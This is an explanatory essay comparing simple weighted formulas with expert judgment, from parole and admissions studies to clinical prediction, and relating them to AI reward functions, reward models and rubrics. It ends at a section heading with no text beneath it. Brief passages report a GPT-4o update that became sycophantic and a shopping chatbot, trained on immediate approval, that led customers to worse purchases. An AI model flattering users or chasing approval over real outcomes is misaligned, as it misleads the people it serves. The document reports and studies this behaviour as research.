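# Simple weighted formulas, expert judgment and learned reward functions

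## Experts, formulas and reward functions

A weighted sum is one of the simplest ways to turn several facts about a case into a single score. It multiplies each fact by a number that stands for its importance and adds up the results. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared such sums with expert judgment in parole hearings, clinics and admissions offices. AI developers use them to score a system's behaviour during training, so that the system learns to do more of what scores well. In both fields, the weights usually come from a person who writes them down or a procedure that fits them to data.

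Whether the older findings apply to AI depends on what the researchers compared. A small example shows the possibilities.

### Five ways to rank an applicant

A psychology department has to rank applicants for its doctoral programme. Each file holds a score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE, an American admissions test), an undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and letters of recommendation, which a member of staff has rated from 1 to 5. These are the cues, the information about a case that someone uses to predict or score it. The department wants to predict how well each applicant will do, measured by professors' ratings of the student some years later. Those ratings are the outcome.

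The psychologist Robyn Dawes posed the problem with two applicants in his 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. One, whom we will call Ana, has a GRE score of 750 and a GPA of 3.3. The other, Ben, has a GRE score of 680 and a GPA of 3.7. We will also suppose that Ana's letters earn a 4 and Ben's a 3.

The department can give both files to an experienced professor, who reads them and reaches an overall verdict without following a fixed rule. This is called holistic judgment, or "clinical" prediction in the older literature. Dawes thought most judges would agree that strength in one cue should make up for weakness in another. But it is hard to judge by how much, since many judges have little idea how GRE scores and grades are spread among applicants.

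The alternative is a mechanical rule, a fixed procedure that always gives the same answer for the same cues. The department first standardizes each cue. It subtracts the applicants' average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. Without this step, the test score would dominate a sum such as 750 + 3.3 + 4, and a full grade point would count no more than a single point on the test. Suppose the averages are 650 for the GRE, 3.5 for grades and 3.5 for letters, with standard deviations of 50, 0.2 and 1. Ana's standardized cues are then +2.0, −1.0 and +0.5, and Ben's are +0.6, +1.0 and −0.5.

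With equal weights, Ana gets 1.5 and Ben 1.1, so Ana comes first. If the committee thinks grades matter most and sets weights of 0.2 for the test, 0.5 for grades and 0.3 for letters, Ana gets 0.05 and Ben 0.47. Ben now comes first, although nothing in their files has changed.

The committee can also fit the weights to data. One option is to take past files and find the weights that best reproduce the ratings its own members gave them. The result is a model of the judge, which older authors call "bootstrapping". *GRADE*, by Waters and Miikkulainen, describes a related machine learning system used at the University of Texas at Austin, which learned from past admissions decisions to predict how likely the computer science committee was to admit each new applicant. The other option is to find the weights that best predict how the department's past students turned out.

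Dawes calls a weighted sum a proper linear model if its weights are fitted to best predict the outcome, which here is how students turned out. A weighted sum with weights chosen any other way is an improper linear model, whether the weights are equal, intuitive or random. The model of the judge is also improper, because its weights come from data about the judge rather than the outcome.

Researchers usually compare the methods by their validity, the correlation between predictions and the outcome. A validity of 1 means that the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the group of students used to fit them, so researchers use cross-validation, which means fitting the weights on some cases and measuring validity on others. For students at the University of Oregon, the validity of Dawes's fitted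 model fell from .54 to .38 under cross-validation.

### Reward functions

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function turns what it did into a number, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many reward functions have the same form as the admissions formula:

R(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x)

Here x is whatever the function scores, such as a car journey or an answer to a question. The list φ(x) holds the measured features, or cues, of x, and w holds their weights.

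*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses driving as an example, with terms such as trip duration and cost. Suppose an engineer deducts 1 point per minute, 2 per dollar and 10 per hard braking. A trip of 30 minutes that costs 4 dollars and includes one hard braking scores −30 − 8 − 10 = −48. A trip of 24 minutes that costs 6 dollars and includes two hard brakings scores −24 − 12 − 20 = −56, so the slower trip scores higher. The weights work as exchange rates, and this engineer has made one hard braking as bad as ten minutes of delay.

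That is a hand-set reward, meaning that people wrote its terms and weights. Shi and Knox note that even expert practitioners commonly arrive at the weights by trial and error.

Shi and Knox use a plain sum partly because Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued in a 2000 paper that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and are generally sufficient, since the terms themselves can be nonlinear. If each extra minute of delay is worse than the last, the engineer can add a term for the square of the minutes. People can also read a linear reward and see the tradeoffs it makes. Shi and Knox's method keeps the written terms and fits only the weights. A person compares pairs of imagined trips, and each answer rules out every set of weights that would rank the pair the other way. For example, someone who prefers the faster trip above rules out the weights 1, 2 and 10.

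Most language models get their rewards from something less legible. A reward model is a reward function fitted to data, usually to people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. A language model with a small extra layer on top reads a prompt and an answer and produces one number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

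P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a person chooses A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, since only the difference counts. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the first example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B.

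The extra layer is usually linear, so the score is again a weighted sum. But φ(x) is now the language model's internal representation of the answer, typically thousands of numbers that nobody picked. The admissions committee chose its three cues and knew whether each should raise or lower the score, whereas the developers of a reward model choose the examples, and training finds both the cues and the weights.

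### The same five ways in AI training

Each way of ranking applicants has a counterpart in the training of AI systems.

| Method | Ranking applicants | Scoring an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic judgment | A professor reads the file and gives one overall rating | A language model reads the answer and gives one overall score |
| Hand-set weights | The committee writes down what each cue counts for | Developers write down what each term or rubric item counts for |
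| Equal weights | Staff standardize the cues and add them | Every rubric item counts the same |
| Weights fitted to the expert's verdicts | A model of the judge predicts the committee's ratings | A reward model predicts people's preferences |
| Weights fitted to outcomes | A proper linear model predicts later performance | A reward model predicts test results or correct answers |

The parallel is closest for rubrics. A rubric is a list of separate requirements, called rubric items. A grader, itself a language model, scores the output on each item, and a formula combines the scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the normalized weighted sum as the standard formula.

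In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried three of the methods in one set of experiments on medical and scientific questions. In the first version, a language model rated each answer as a whole from 1 to 10. The second applied the same generic items to every question and weighted them equally. In the third, a language model wrote items for each question and sorted them into categories. The researchers set the category weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If a question has one item of each sort and an answer misses only the important one, the answer's reward is (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9)/2.9, or about 0.76. The second and third versions differed in both items and weights, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the weights.

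The ordinary reward model loosely corresponds to the model of the judge. The older models usually imitated one expert, whereas a reward model pools the choices of many people and learns its own cues.

Developers need a record of outcomes to fit weights to them. In programming, test results provide one. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from the early steps of a coding task whether the finished work would pass its tests. A language model wrote the rubric items and initial weights, and the researchers then searched for the weights that agreed best with the test results. On 3,410 pairs of attempts held out from the search, the new weights ranked 72.88% correctly, compared with 66.41% for the original weights.

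### Judging cases and setting weights

The psychologist Paul Meehl set the terms of the older debate in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) restates his question as whether a rule based on past rates or a specialist's informal judgment predicts more accurately when a decision has a small set of possible outcomes and a fixed collection of data. Both use the same information, but the specialist combines it afresh for each case while the rule always combines it the same way.

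A hand-set reward is a rule. The engineer who deducted ten points for hard braking set the weights once, and a computer applies them to every trip, so the engineer doesn't judge each trip individually. Dawes's term for this kind of rule is an improper linear model.

A study in which a formula beats experts is not by itself evidence that a learned reward beats a written one, because both kinds of reward are formulas. Some of the formulas in the older studies did not have fitted weights. In the earliest study Meehl found, a 1928 study of parole, Ernest Burgess scored each of 21 factors as 0 or 1 and added them up, which gave every factor equal weight.

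Writing down weights is itself an act of expert judgment, and the older studies show that experts are bad at combining information. But written weights do remove one source of error, which is inconsistency. A professor may weigh grades heavily in one file and lightly in the next, and writing the weights down prevents this. It does not help if the professor weighs grades wrongly in every file. How much wrong weights matter depends on how sensitive the sum is to its weights, and to find that out researchers have to keep the cues fixed and change only the weights. Dawes made such comparisons, and in the Oregon data equal weights did better than cross-validated fitted ones. Yao and colleagues also made one, and there the fitted weights did better. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compares equal, official and learned weights on the same rubric items.

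In AI training, the direct counterpart to Meehl's question is whether to reward a system by a language model's overall verdict or by a formula over separate items. The match is imperfect. Lambert notes that developers commonly switch off the randomness in the judging model's output to make its ratings vary less. The same answer should then get much the same score twice, which can't be expected of a tired human judge. But the model may still weigh the same virtues differently in two different answers.

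### Approval and outcomes

Fitted weights are only as good as the target used to fit them. A reward model trained on preferences predicts which answer people will choose. If that is the outcome of interest, the model is the counterpart of a proper linear model. If developers instead want true answers, or advice that works out well, the same model is a model of the judge, and it reproduces the judges' systematic errors. More comparisons of the same kind will make it better at predicting approval but will not remove those errors. Most reward models have this limitation. Lambert calls models fitted to labels of correct and incorrect answers a relatively niche area, while most preference training uses the Bradley-Terry model.

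The gap between approval and outcome has appeared in a deployed product. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this signal and the other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic.

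In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the gap more directly. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on preferences, with a language model standing in for the customers. For one version, the simulated customer judged the conversation as soon as it ended, and for the other, it first learned something about how the purchase would turn out. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one version or the other. Satisfaction straight after the conversation was nearly the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first chatbot and 3.69 for the second, but the second chatbot's customers made better purchases. On a scale where a suitable item at the lowest price scores 1, buying nothing scores 0 and an unsuitable item scores −1, customers of the first chatbot averaged −0.16 and customers of the second 0.43. Regret rates were 64% and 23%. The set-up favours a large gap, since the chatbot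 could see product details that the customers could not, but people often consult an assistant because it knows something they don't.

Fitting to outcomes can be hard to distinguish from fitting to approval, and it is sometimes impossible. The outcome in Dawes's Oregon study was the opinions of professors, which Dawes defended on the ground that those opinions largely decide which job, if any, a graduate gets. The outcome that matters may also have no measure. Dawes suggested that an admissions committee would really like to predict something like "professional self-actualization", which has no precise definition and which nobody could assess until some twenty years after the doctorate. Without a measured outcome, nobody can fit a proper linear model, so the weights have to come from people, either through their verdicts on particular cases or because someone writes the weights down. Much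 of what people ask of AI assistants, such as advice on a career or a quarrel, has no measured outcome.

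## The evidence that formulas match or beat experts

### Burgess's parole score

Parole has the kind of measured outcome that advice on a career or a quarrel lacks, because officials record who breaks its terms. In the 1920s, Ernest Burgess studied the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, describes how he built his score. Burgess sorted the men by 21 items, such as type of offence, nationality and number of associates. On each item, a man got one point if he belonged to a category that violated parole less often than average. In Burgess's published table, which covers 1,000 of the men, violations fall steadily as the score rises:

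| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Prison psychiatrists had also judged the men, marking each as likely to violate parole, unlikely to, or uncertain. Recht reports that one psychiatrist's predictions of success were right 85% of the time and predictions of failure 30% of the time. A second psychiatrist's figures were 80% and 51%. A rule that predicts success for anyone with at least ten points was right 86% of the time about successes and 51% about failures. The rule did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both counts, and it also gave an answer for the men the psychiatrists had marked as uncertain. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic)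 and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, give a slightly different account, in which three psychiatrists were slightly better than the score at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure.

Burgess set the points using the same records on which he tested them, which gave him an advantage over the psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl think this hardly matters, because he had so many cases and didn't try to find the best weights.

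The table also shows that a winning formula can reduce errors only modestly. About 285 of the 1,000 men violated parole, so predicting success for every man would have produced 285 errors. The ten-point rule produces 278. The best cut-off in the table, seven points, produces 243, about 15% fewer than predicting success for everyone. This was typical of the field, as Schuessler reports an average reduction in error of 16% across 22 published parole tables. The score was much better at identifying the extremes, since almost nobody in the top group violated parole and three-quarters of the bottom group did, but most men were in between.

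People who knew the prisoners personally did not beat the formula either, so the psychiatrists' lack of familiarity with the men may not explain their results. In the 1930s, Ferris Laune asked several prisoners for their hunches about 150 fellow inmates they knew. By 1950, researchers could check what had happened to 110 of them. According to Schuessler, the hunches had done slightly worse than Burgess's method, and neither had done much better than the overall rate.

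### Meehl's question

Meehl had found about 20 such comparisons by the time he published his book in 1954. Recht notes that Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, which his claim did not cover.

Meehl also distinguished the kind of data from the method of combining it. An interviewer's impression is data, and a formula can use it once someone records it in a form that a clerk or computer can process. The claim that formulas predict better is therefore only about combining data, and experts may still be the best at collecting it.

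A 1941 study by Wittman tested a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were fairly objective, such as how long the illness had lasted, and others were pure psychiatric interpretation, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Its weights were judgments based on the importance that earlier studies had given each item, so the scale was an improper linear model. Hospital staff made their own forecasts at a conference before treatment began. From the figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%. The comparison probably favored the psychiatrists, because a staff meeting also decided how well each patient had recovered. The scale used the sort of impressions that psychiatrists routinely form, and combined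 them better than the psychiatrists did.

In other studies, the experts had far more information than the formula. Sarbin (1943) compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from two cues, a college aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both cues, further aptitude tests, a personality inventory, a vocational interest test, an eight-page form about the student's life and notes from a preliminary interview. They then interviewed the student themselves. The equation was about as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men, for whom it explained 8% more of the variance in grades.

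Grove and Meehl report that the formula did at least as well as the experts in every early study. Meehl had originally counted one study as a win for the clinicians, but a later check showed that the researchers had inflated their statistics and that it should have counted as a tie. More comparisons followed, and in 1986 Meehl wrote that no other controversy in social science had produced so many different studies pointing so uniformly in the same direction.

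### The two meta-analyses

William Grove and his colleagues tested this claim more systematically. They looked for every study published in English since the 1920s that compared a human prediction with a mechanical one on a question about health or human behaviour. They found 136 studies, with 617 comparisons. The subjects included medical diagnosis, success in training, parole violations and the bankruptcy of firms, and the judges ranged from people with no experience to medical specialists.

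The researchers left out studies in which the experts and the formula judged different people, since one group might have been easier to predict. They also left out comparisons in which the experts could decline to judge hard cases but the formula had to judge them all. In most of the included studies, the experts had more information than the formula, and they never had less. Extra information could therefore explain a win for the experts, but not a win for the formula.

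Each study counted once, represented by the median of its comparisons. Grove and Meehl call a difference substantial if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct, or between validities of .50 and .57. By this standard, the formula won in 64 studies, the experts won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 as *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. They found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and that the formula won substantially in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on how they ran the analysis. Recht adds that the results were lopsided, with formulas more often far ahead when they won.

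In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second meta-analysis, limited to predictions by mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies. In the strictest part of their sample, 52% of the 48 comparisons favoured the formula, 38% were close and 10% favoured the practitioner. The formulas were about 13% more accurate on average. The two reviews cover many of the same decades and topics, so the second is not fully independent of the first.

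In both reviews, a large share of the comparisons were near-ties, which don't show that the formula is more accurate. Grove and Meehl would still choose the formula in these cases because it usually costs less to use. That is sensible for a parole board with thousands of files, but the argument is weaker where an expert will examine the case anyway, as a doctor does.

Grove and Meehl found no area in which experts do better, though they had hoped to. The eight studies in which experts beat the formula had no subject, profession or other obvious feature in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and to the experts' extra information. Longer training and more experience made little or no difference to how well experts did against the formula.

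Sums with fitted weights did best, and simple sums of raw scores did less well. This may be weak evidence about equal weights in general, since Dawes standardized the cues in his equally weighted sums, which did much better.

### Diagnostic rules and doctors

Doctors have done better against formulas than the psychologists' studies suggest. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, collected 31 studies in which doctors and a statistical rule diagnosed the same patients. The conditions included blood clots, broken ankles, appendicitis and throat infections. The reviewers accepted a rule only if researchers had tested it on patients not used to develop it, a kind of test Burgess had not done.

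In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of diagnoses, and in nine of those the rule also cleared more patients of the disease. In eight comparisons, the rule missed more diagnoses, and it raised fewer false alarms in only two of those eight. In the last two, the rule missed fewer diagnoses but raised more false alarms. Most of the studies had design weaknesses. One of the most common probably favoured the rules, because researchers often calculated the rule's result when they might already have known the diagnosis.

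Two of the studies show why it can be hard to say whether a rule or a doctor does better. Among 7,940 emergency patients examined for a clot in the lung, doctors identified 69% of those who had one and correctly cleared 70% of those who did not. The figures for the Wells score, a short points rule, were 68% and 72%. In a similar study of 8,138 patients, another rule, called PERC, identified 96% of the clots, compared with 71% for the doctors. But it cleared only 25% of the patients without a clot, while the doctors cleared 69%. Whether PERC is better than the doctors depends on how much worse it is to miss a clot than to scan someone who doesn't have one. Sanders and colleagues think that differences of this kind, in how readily a rule or a doctor classifies a patient as ill, explain most of the gaps in their review.

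Stroke prognosis gives a cleaner comparison. Thompson, Murray and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Statistical and Clinical Predictions of Functional Outcome after Ischemic Stroke*, asked 18 doctors at an Edinburgh hospital to predict how disabled their patients would be in six months. They followed 931 patients and applied five existing formulas to them. The doctors identified 44% of the patients who ended up dead or dependent on others, and wrongly predicted this outcome for about 4% of the rest. The formulas identified 38% to 45% when their cut-offs were set to give the same rate of false alarms. The doctors were also about as good as the formulas at ranking patients by how disabled they would become.

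This was a hard test for the formulas, because other researchers had developed them using patients from other places, including Taiwan, Sweden and Germany, and had designed some to predict slightly different outcomes. The formulas still ranked patients by risk about as well as doctors who saw them in person. Their estimates of the actual risk were less reliable, and four of the five consistently underestimated it. A hospital could use such a formula to decide which patients to see first, but would have to adjust it before using it to tell a family the odds.

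### Bail and reoffending

In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail decisions in New York City. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The researchers trained a model on past cases to predict who would fail to appear in court. The model combined many decision trees, each of which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, rather than computing a weighted sum of a few cues.

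Comparing this model with judges is difficult because researchers see outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released, and can't know whether those who stayed in jail would have come back to court. Burgess's successors faced the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with it by using differences in leniency between judges who receive similar cases. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the model pick out the riskiest to jail, until the total share in jail matched that of the stricter judges. They could then compare the outcomes of the remaining defendants with those of the defendants whom the stricter judges had released.

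They estimate that following the model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. These numbers come from a simulation, and judges may care about things other than the outcome the model predicts. But the judges also made mistakes in cases that weren't borderline, releasing nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%.

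In the same year, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They recruited people online to predict whether 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years, based on a short description of each defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal history. Individuals were right about 62% of the time on average, and the majority vote of 20 people was right 67% of the time. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, was right 65% of the time.

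People with no legal training matched COMPAS, a commercial product, and so did a linear model that Dressel and Farid fitted to just two cues, age and the number of previous convictions. The model was right about 67% of the time. Their study is evidence against the idea that COMPAS has special predictive ability, but it is weaker evidence against formulas in general.

Dressel and Farid also gave the participants feedback that a judge does not get, telling them after each answer whether they had been right. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with and without this feedback in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020). With feedback and the same data, they got almost the same result as Dressel and Farid. On three other datasets, the algorithms beat the participants, and the gap was especially wide when the participants got no feedback. The algorithms also did better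 when both they and the participants received a longer list of risk factors.

Feedback helps in part because it shows people how common reoffending is. In the Broward County data, nearly half of the defendants reoffended, so someone who guesses the chances are about even will be roughly right. Where reoffending is rare, the same guess produces many false alarms, and only feedback or statistics can correct it. A judge may wait months or years to find out what a defendant did, and never learns whether those who stayed in jail would have reoffended if released. The people whose preferences train a reward model seldom get such feedback either.

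### Simple formulas and complex ones

For a long time, making formulas more complicated improved their predictions surprisingly little. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for children and their families when the children were 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had data on more than 4,000 families, with nearly 13,000 variables for each, and could use any method. Even the best entries explained only about 20% of the variation in the two most predictable outcomes and about 5% in the others. They were only slightly better than a simple regression with four cues that an expert had picked.

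Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues found a similar result in medicine in 2019. They reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. On average, machine learning had no advantage in the comparisons with a low risk of bias and did better only in those with a high risk of bias.

These results no longer show which method is the best available. In 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial data tables. Given a new table of up to about 10,000 cases, it predicts the missing outcomes within seconds. On standard benchmarks, it beat the strongest earlier methods even after those had been tuned for hours. Linear models do much worse on such benchmarks. But the benchmarks cover many kinds of data, including some outcomes that follow complicated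 patterns a weighted sum can't capture. There may be few such patterns when the cues hold little information about the outcome, as in the Fragile Families data.

Simple checklists still predict many medical outcomes almost as accurately as logistic regression and decision trees. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) had a language model propose yes-or-no rules about a patient, kept those that performed well on hospital data, and combined a few of them into a checklist in which each rule is worth one point. They measured accuracy as the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Over eight tasks, the checklists averaged 0.71, logistic regression 0.72 and decision trees 0.73. The gap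 was larger for acute kidney injury, where a decision tree scored 0.85 and the checklist 0.79, but for heart failure the checklist was slightly ahead.

These checklists can give a measurement more weight by using it in more than one rule. One of them, for patients with cystic fibrosis, gives a point if lung function is at or below 50% of the expected level and another if it is at or below 30%, so a patient with very poor lungs gets two points from a single measurement. The choice of rules also mattered a good deal. When a language model wrote the checklists and its proposals were not checked against data, the average fell from 0.71 to 0.59. The model produced plausible rules either way, but recorded outcomes were needed to find out which rules were predictive.

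### Language models in place of the expert

A language model can also take the expert's role and predict the outcome directly from a description of the case. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models survey data on people in 64 countries, including their income, health, education and marital status, and asked each model to predict how satisfied each person was with life. An ordinary linear regression missed the person's own rating by 1.37 points on average. The language models missed by 1.57 to 1.80 points, which is 15% to 31% more.

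The researchers then worked out how much weight the language models had implicitly given each cue, much as one would model a human judge. The models put too little weight on income and on how free people felt to run their own lives. Most put too much on education, which does little for life satisfaction once you account for income and similar facts. They also missed most of the differences between countries, although they were given where each person lived. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models follow what people usually write about a good life, and much of that writing comes from rich countries.

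The regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to thousands of answers from the same survey, while the language models had to rely on what they already knew. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measures the value of that knowledge as the number of recorded cases a conventional method needs to predict as well as a language model that has seen none. For example, if a formula fitted to 50 cases does as well as the language model, and one fitted to 49 does not, the language model's knowledge is worth 50 cases.

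Gao and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on an American household survey that came out after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorized the answers. The model received a description of each person and had to predict their hourly wage, whether they owned their home, and whether they drank or smoked. It predicted home ownership as well as a method fitted to at least 590 cases. The figure was at least 41 for drinking and at least 17 for wages. For smoking, the researchers could not show that the model had any advantage over a method fitted to a single case.

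A developer with no record of outcomes, or only a few dozen cases, might therefore get better predictions from a language model than from a fitted formula, but with thousands of cases the formula would usually be better. The number of cases needed varies so much between questions that the developer has to collect some outcomes to find it. GPT-4 and the four models that Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested are now old, and a current model may do as well as a formula fitted to many more cases. The developer would still have to check a better model's answers against outcomes, because nothing in GPT-4's answers about smoking showed that they were less useful than its answers about houses.

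## Why adding up cues works even with crude weights

A weighted sum of cues predicts about as well as many experts, often with weights that nobody chose carefully. It does this even though it treats every case the same way and leaves out most of what an expert could notice. There are four main reasons. The sum always gives the same prediction for the same cues. It loses little accuracy when its weights are somewhat wrong. Crude weights avoid the errors that come from fitting weights to only a few cases. And people who know the subject have usually picked the cues.

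### Consistency

To find out why an expert's predictions fall short, psychologists use the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed to study visual perception. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model gets its name because a judge cannot see the outcome directly and has to view it through the cues, as if through a lens. In a 1955 study, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between their estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was .47. This correlation alone doesn't show whether the psychologists gave the features the wrong weights, applied good weights inconsistently or had poor cues.

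An equation from 1964, which the psychologist Ledyard Tucker put into its present form, separates these possibilities. The researcher fits two weighted sums to the same cues, one to predict the outcome and the other to predict the judge's verdicts. The judge's validity is then

validity = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- Re is the correlation between the first sum and the outcome. It measures how well any weighted sum of these cues could predict.
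- Rs is the correlation between the second sum and the judge's actual verdicts. It measures how closely the judge sticks to one set of weights.
- G is the correlation between the two sums. It measures how well the judge's implicit weights match the best ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge picks up something real that the sums miss, such as an unrecorded cue or a telling combination of cues.

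The model of the judge applies the judge's weights consistently to every case, so its validity is G·Re. For example, a judge might have good but imperfect weights (G = .9), cues that predict the outcome moderately well (Re = .6), and verdicts that follow the weights loosely (Rs = .7). If C is 0, the judge's validity is .9 × .6 × .7, or .38, and the model's is .9 × .6, or .54. The model predicts the outcome better than the judge does, and building it requires no recorded outcomes.

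Now suppose the judge also notices things that the sums leave out, so that C is .3. The second half of the equation adds .3 × .8 × .71, or .17. The judge's validity rises to .55, just above the model's. With these numbers, the judge does better than the model if C is above about .28.

Researchers usually call Rs consistency, but inconsistency is only one reason it can be low. A tired professor may rate the same file differently on different days. A professor may also use the cues in a way that no weighted sum can reproduce, for example by caring about grades only when the test score is high. The model of the judge removes both the random variation and these more complex patterns. A language model with its randomness switched off has little random variation to remove, so replacing it with a weighted sum would help only if its more complex patterns were mostly mistakes.

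In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested the idea on a task that should have favored the experts. The cues were 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long personality questionnaire. From these, 29 clinical psychologists rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic (roughly, out of touch with reality) rather than neurotic (distressed but in touch with it). Clinicians believed that the pattern among the scores mattered most and that adding them up would miss it.

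The average values were G = .68, Re = .46, Rs = .77 and C = .08. With these values, the first half of the equation comes to .24 and the second to .05, for a total close to the clinicians' actual average validity of .28. Their models averaged .31. Departing from their own weights lowered the typical clinician's validity by about .07, and whatever they saw beyond the weighted sum raised it by about .05. The models' advantage was small but widespread, since 86% of them beat the clinicians they came from. When Goldberg built each model on only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, 72% of the models still beat their clinicians.

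Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians. This average had a validity of .35, better than the typical model. A model of the average did slightly worse, at .33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so a model had little left to remove. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, similarly argues that an AI system trained to predict people's answers will be more accurate than the average person it learned from if it always gives something close to the average answer.

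Later reviews found gains of varying size. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results from 259 tasks, many of them laboratory exercises. The judges' validity averaged .55 and that of their models .64. In Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, which covers 52 more realistic tasks and 1,110 models, the average gain was .07. It was .12 for novices but only .03 for experts, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .10, so the gain for experts could easily be zero. Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 tasks in which the model did better, but by the rounded figures in their table, it was ahead in 35, tied in 6 and behind in 11. The estimated gain rises to .23 after corrections for measurement error and similar problems, but that figure comes from a smaller set of tasks, and those errors are still present when someone uses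 a model in practice.

This fits Camerer's theoretical conclusion, in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981), that replacing judges with models of their judgments should slightly improve predictions under almost any realistic conditions.

The main threat to the model is a large C, but C is usually small. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) go further in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, concluding that the part of a judgment that no weighted sum captures is unrelated to accuracy. But in Karelaia and Hogarth's figures, C averaged .03 when researchers gave judges the cues and .13 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves. In the second case, the judges were probably using information that the researchers did not know about.

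Bankers seemed for a while to be an exception. Dawes describes a 1976 study in which Robert Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms on average, models of the officers were right about 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg replied that many of the ratios were highly skewed, with a few firms far from the rest. After he rescaled the ratios and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models beat the officers. The gap in accuracy was small both before and after the rescaling. A single cue, the ratio of assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better. The choice and scaling of the cues mattered more than whether a banker or a model of the banker combined them.

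### The flat maximum

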